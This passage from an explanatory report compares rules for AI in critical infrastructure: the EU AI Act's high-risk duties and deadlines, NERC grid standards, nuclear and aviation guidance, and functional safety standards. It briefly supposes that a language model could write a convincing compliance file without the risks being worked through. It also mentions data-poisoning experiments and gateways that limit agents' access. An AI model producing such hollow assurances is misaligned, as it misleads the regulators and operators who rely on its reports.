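The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, are meant to help with such cases. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft also requires the operator to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. If two waterworks bought the same safety tool and only one was designated, only that one would be using high-risk AI in this category. This spares smaller operators paperwork, but a wrong dose could also harm their customers.

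The European Commission's draft gives examples from each sector. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is a safety component, but a maintenance model for a gas pipeline is not, because it doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. A model that forecasts electricity demand isn't a safety component either if other equipment handles the core safety functions. The draft therefore gives operators a legal reason to keep AI separate from safety systems, much as usage level D does in the technical report on AI and functional safety.

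Some of the distinctions are very fine. A tool that detects anomalies on the grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check and has no direct safety function. The Commission also excludes a model that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand from the high-risk category. It accepts that a fault in the model could affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in supply, but considers the link to harm indirect. This is hard to reconcile with the view that bad advice can cause almost the same accident as a bad command.

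### Duties and dates

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically. The system must also have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and people must be able to oversee it. The operator must assign trained people to do this, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A plant where faults develop over years should keep its logs longer.

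The Act's data requirements are the closest to the limits described earlier. Training, validation and testing data must meet quality criteria, including being sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A provider selling a dosing model for cold, cloudy water would therefore struggle to justify training it only on summer data. The Act does not similarly require a command gateway, a separate network zone or a one-way gateway.

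For this category, providers normally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. This costs less than outside certification, but a provider that overlooked a weakness in the design may overlook it again in the assessment.

The July amendment postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by EU product law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

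Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and design. A supplier that sells a grid tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

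This exemption could discourage safety improvements. If a supplier adds an input check that significantly changes the design, the whole system becomes subject to the Act, while the less safe version stays exempt. Regulators could reduce this problem by explaining which safety updates count as significant changes.

### Grid, nuclear and aviation rules

The high-voltage grid in North America already has binding security standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States they become enforceable once the energy regulator FERC approves them. For the more important control systems, utilities must block network traffic by default and document a reason for each permitted connection. They must also control who has access, protect sensitive system information and authorise changes to installed software.

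Under NERC's standards, if a utility puts a fault-prediction model on a server inside its protected network, each new outside connection needs a reason, and a new version of the model may need approval as a software change. If the utility instead sends copies of its readings to a model on an outside server, fewer of these controls apply to the model, though the readings may still need protection. NERC wrote the standards for computer systems in general, so they don't set a permitted error rate for AI. They also leave out most local distribution networks.

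A binding cybersecurity rule also requires US nuclear plants to protect digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, which would include an AI tool that performed one of those functions. The US regulator, the NRC, is still considering whether its approach to AI needs to change. In September, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the NRC needs to understand what an AI tool does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that a new AI strategy is due within months.

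In 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI, which advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how independently the AI acts. The principles are not requirements, but existing nuclear law applies to plants that use AI. In Britain, for example, operators have to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so an operator that connects an AI tool to a plant's controls should be able to explain why a safer arrangement was not reasonably practicable.

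The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards AI-specific rules. Its guidance distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works with them as a team and AI that acts more independently. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The EU's July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. The Commission can therefore adapt these requirements to air traffic control and aircraft through aviation law.

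### Functional safety standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), predates most modern machine learning. Its recommendations on software design mention AI only as a way to correct faults, and advise against this at SIL 2 and above. They don't explain how to show that a learned model is safe enough for a given level.

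ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, partly fills the gap with its usage levels and technology classes. As a technical report, it provides information but contains no requirements. A supplier can use it to explain why a tool belongs at level D, but cannot truthfully claim that the tool is certified to it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Until such requirements are in use, assessors have to judge designs largely case by case.

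The EU also wants fewer overlapping standards. According to Orrick, the Commission must now request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. If these standards arrive before the deadlines, a supplier would not have to prepare two sets of evidence for one controller.

### What the rules cover

The table compares the main sources of binding and voluntary limits.

| Source | Status | Data | Software access | Isolation |
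| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Quality criteria for training and test data | Human oversight and event logs, but no required gateway | No specific network design |
| NERC standards | Binding now for covered grid systems | Protect sensitive system information | Control access and authorise software changes | Block unlisted traffic |
| Montana's Act | Binding now for AI that controls infrastructure | Left to the risk policy | Left to the risk policy | Left to the risk policy |
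| CISA's joint guidance | Voluntary | Withhold sensitive data and check quality | Limit active control without a person involved | Send data out without permanent access back in |
| October incident practices | Voluntary, mainly for AI developers | No specific limit on plant data | Give agents the least access they need | Allow only listed destinations, through a monitored gateway |

No single binding rule in the table covers all three limits. The AI Act is strongest on data and the NERC standards are strongest on network access, but the most specific advice on connecting AI to a plant is voluntary.

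### Fixed rules or flexible goals

The case for fixed requirements is that operators can plan for them and inspectors can check them. If a pump's speed may rise by at most 5 points in ten minutes, a short program can check every command in a year's log. Checking whether a system meets the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy takes expert judgement, and two inspectors might reasonably disagree.

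EU lawmakers also wanted certainty about dates. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies now know their deadline but may reach it without an agreed way to show compliance if the standards are late again.

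Critics argue that fixed rules can keep useful tools out of service. If a maintenance model would prevent two pump failures a year and compliance work delays it by 18 months, the plant would have three avoidable failures. The delay would not be worth those failures if the model only gives advice and the pumps have independent protection. The European Union partly accepted this criticism when it narrowed the definition of a safety component, because the old wording could have led to more systems being classified as high-risk than their dangers justified.

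Another criticism is that audits may certify paperwork instead of safety. A provider can have a complete technical file for a gateway that the plant's engineers later bypassed to fix an urgent problem. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection to AI-drafted nuclear licences also applies, since a language model could write a convincing compliance file without anyone working through the risks. CISA says that the difficulty of tracing AI decisions can also complicate regulatory audits.

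Regulators would probably do best to set fixed rules for the boundaries and flexible goals for the model. An inspector can send a forbidden command to a test copy of the gateway and check whether the gateway refuses it. This test is quick and doesn't depend on the provider's documents. A single permitted error rate for every model would make less sense, because a false alarm about a worn bearing matters far less than a missed chlorine overdose.

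### The basis for the requirements

Outsiders can check the basis for some of these requirements. The failure-free hours listed in IEC 61508 follow from statistics, although deciding how safe a particular function must be is partly a matter of judgement. The AI Act's data criteria are consistent with the experiments on data poisoning and the arithmetic of rare faults, but those experiments did not test the Act's wording or measure its effect on plants.

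The case for network isolation rests mainly on engineering judgement and experience of cyberattacks. CISA's position on language models is also a judgement. It is reasonable given how hard it is to show that any learned model meets even the lowest safety integrity level, but it should be open to revision if someone shows that a model does.

Experiments only partly support the requirement for human oversight. People catch some of an AI tool's errors, but in the ship-steering experiments they followed most of the wrong advice. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. Regulators could go further and require plants to test their staff with deliberate errors and measure how many they catch.
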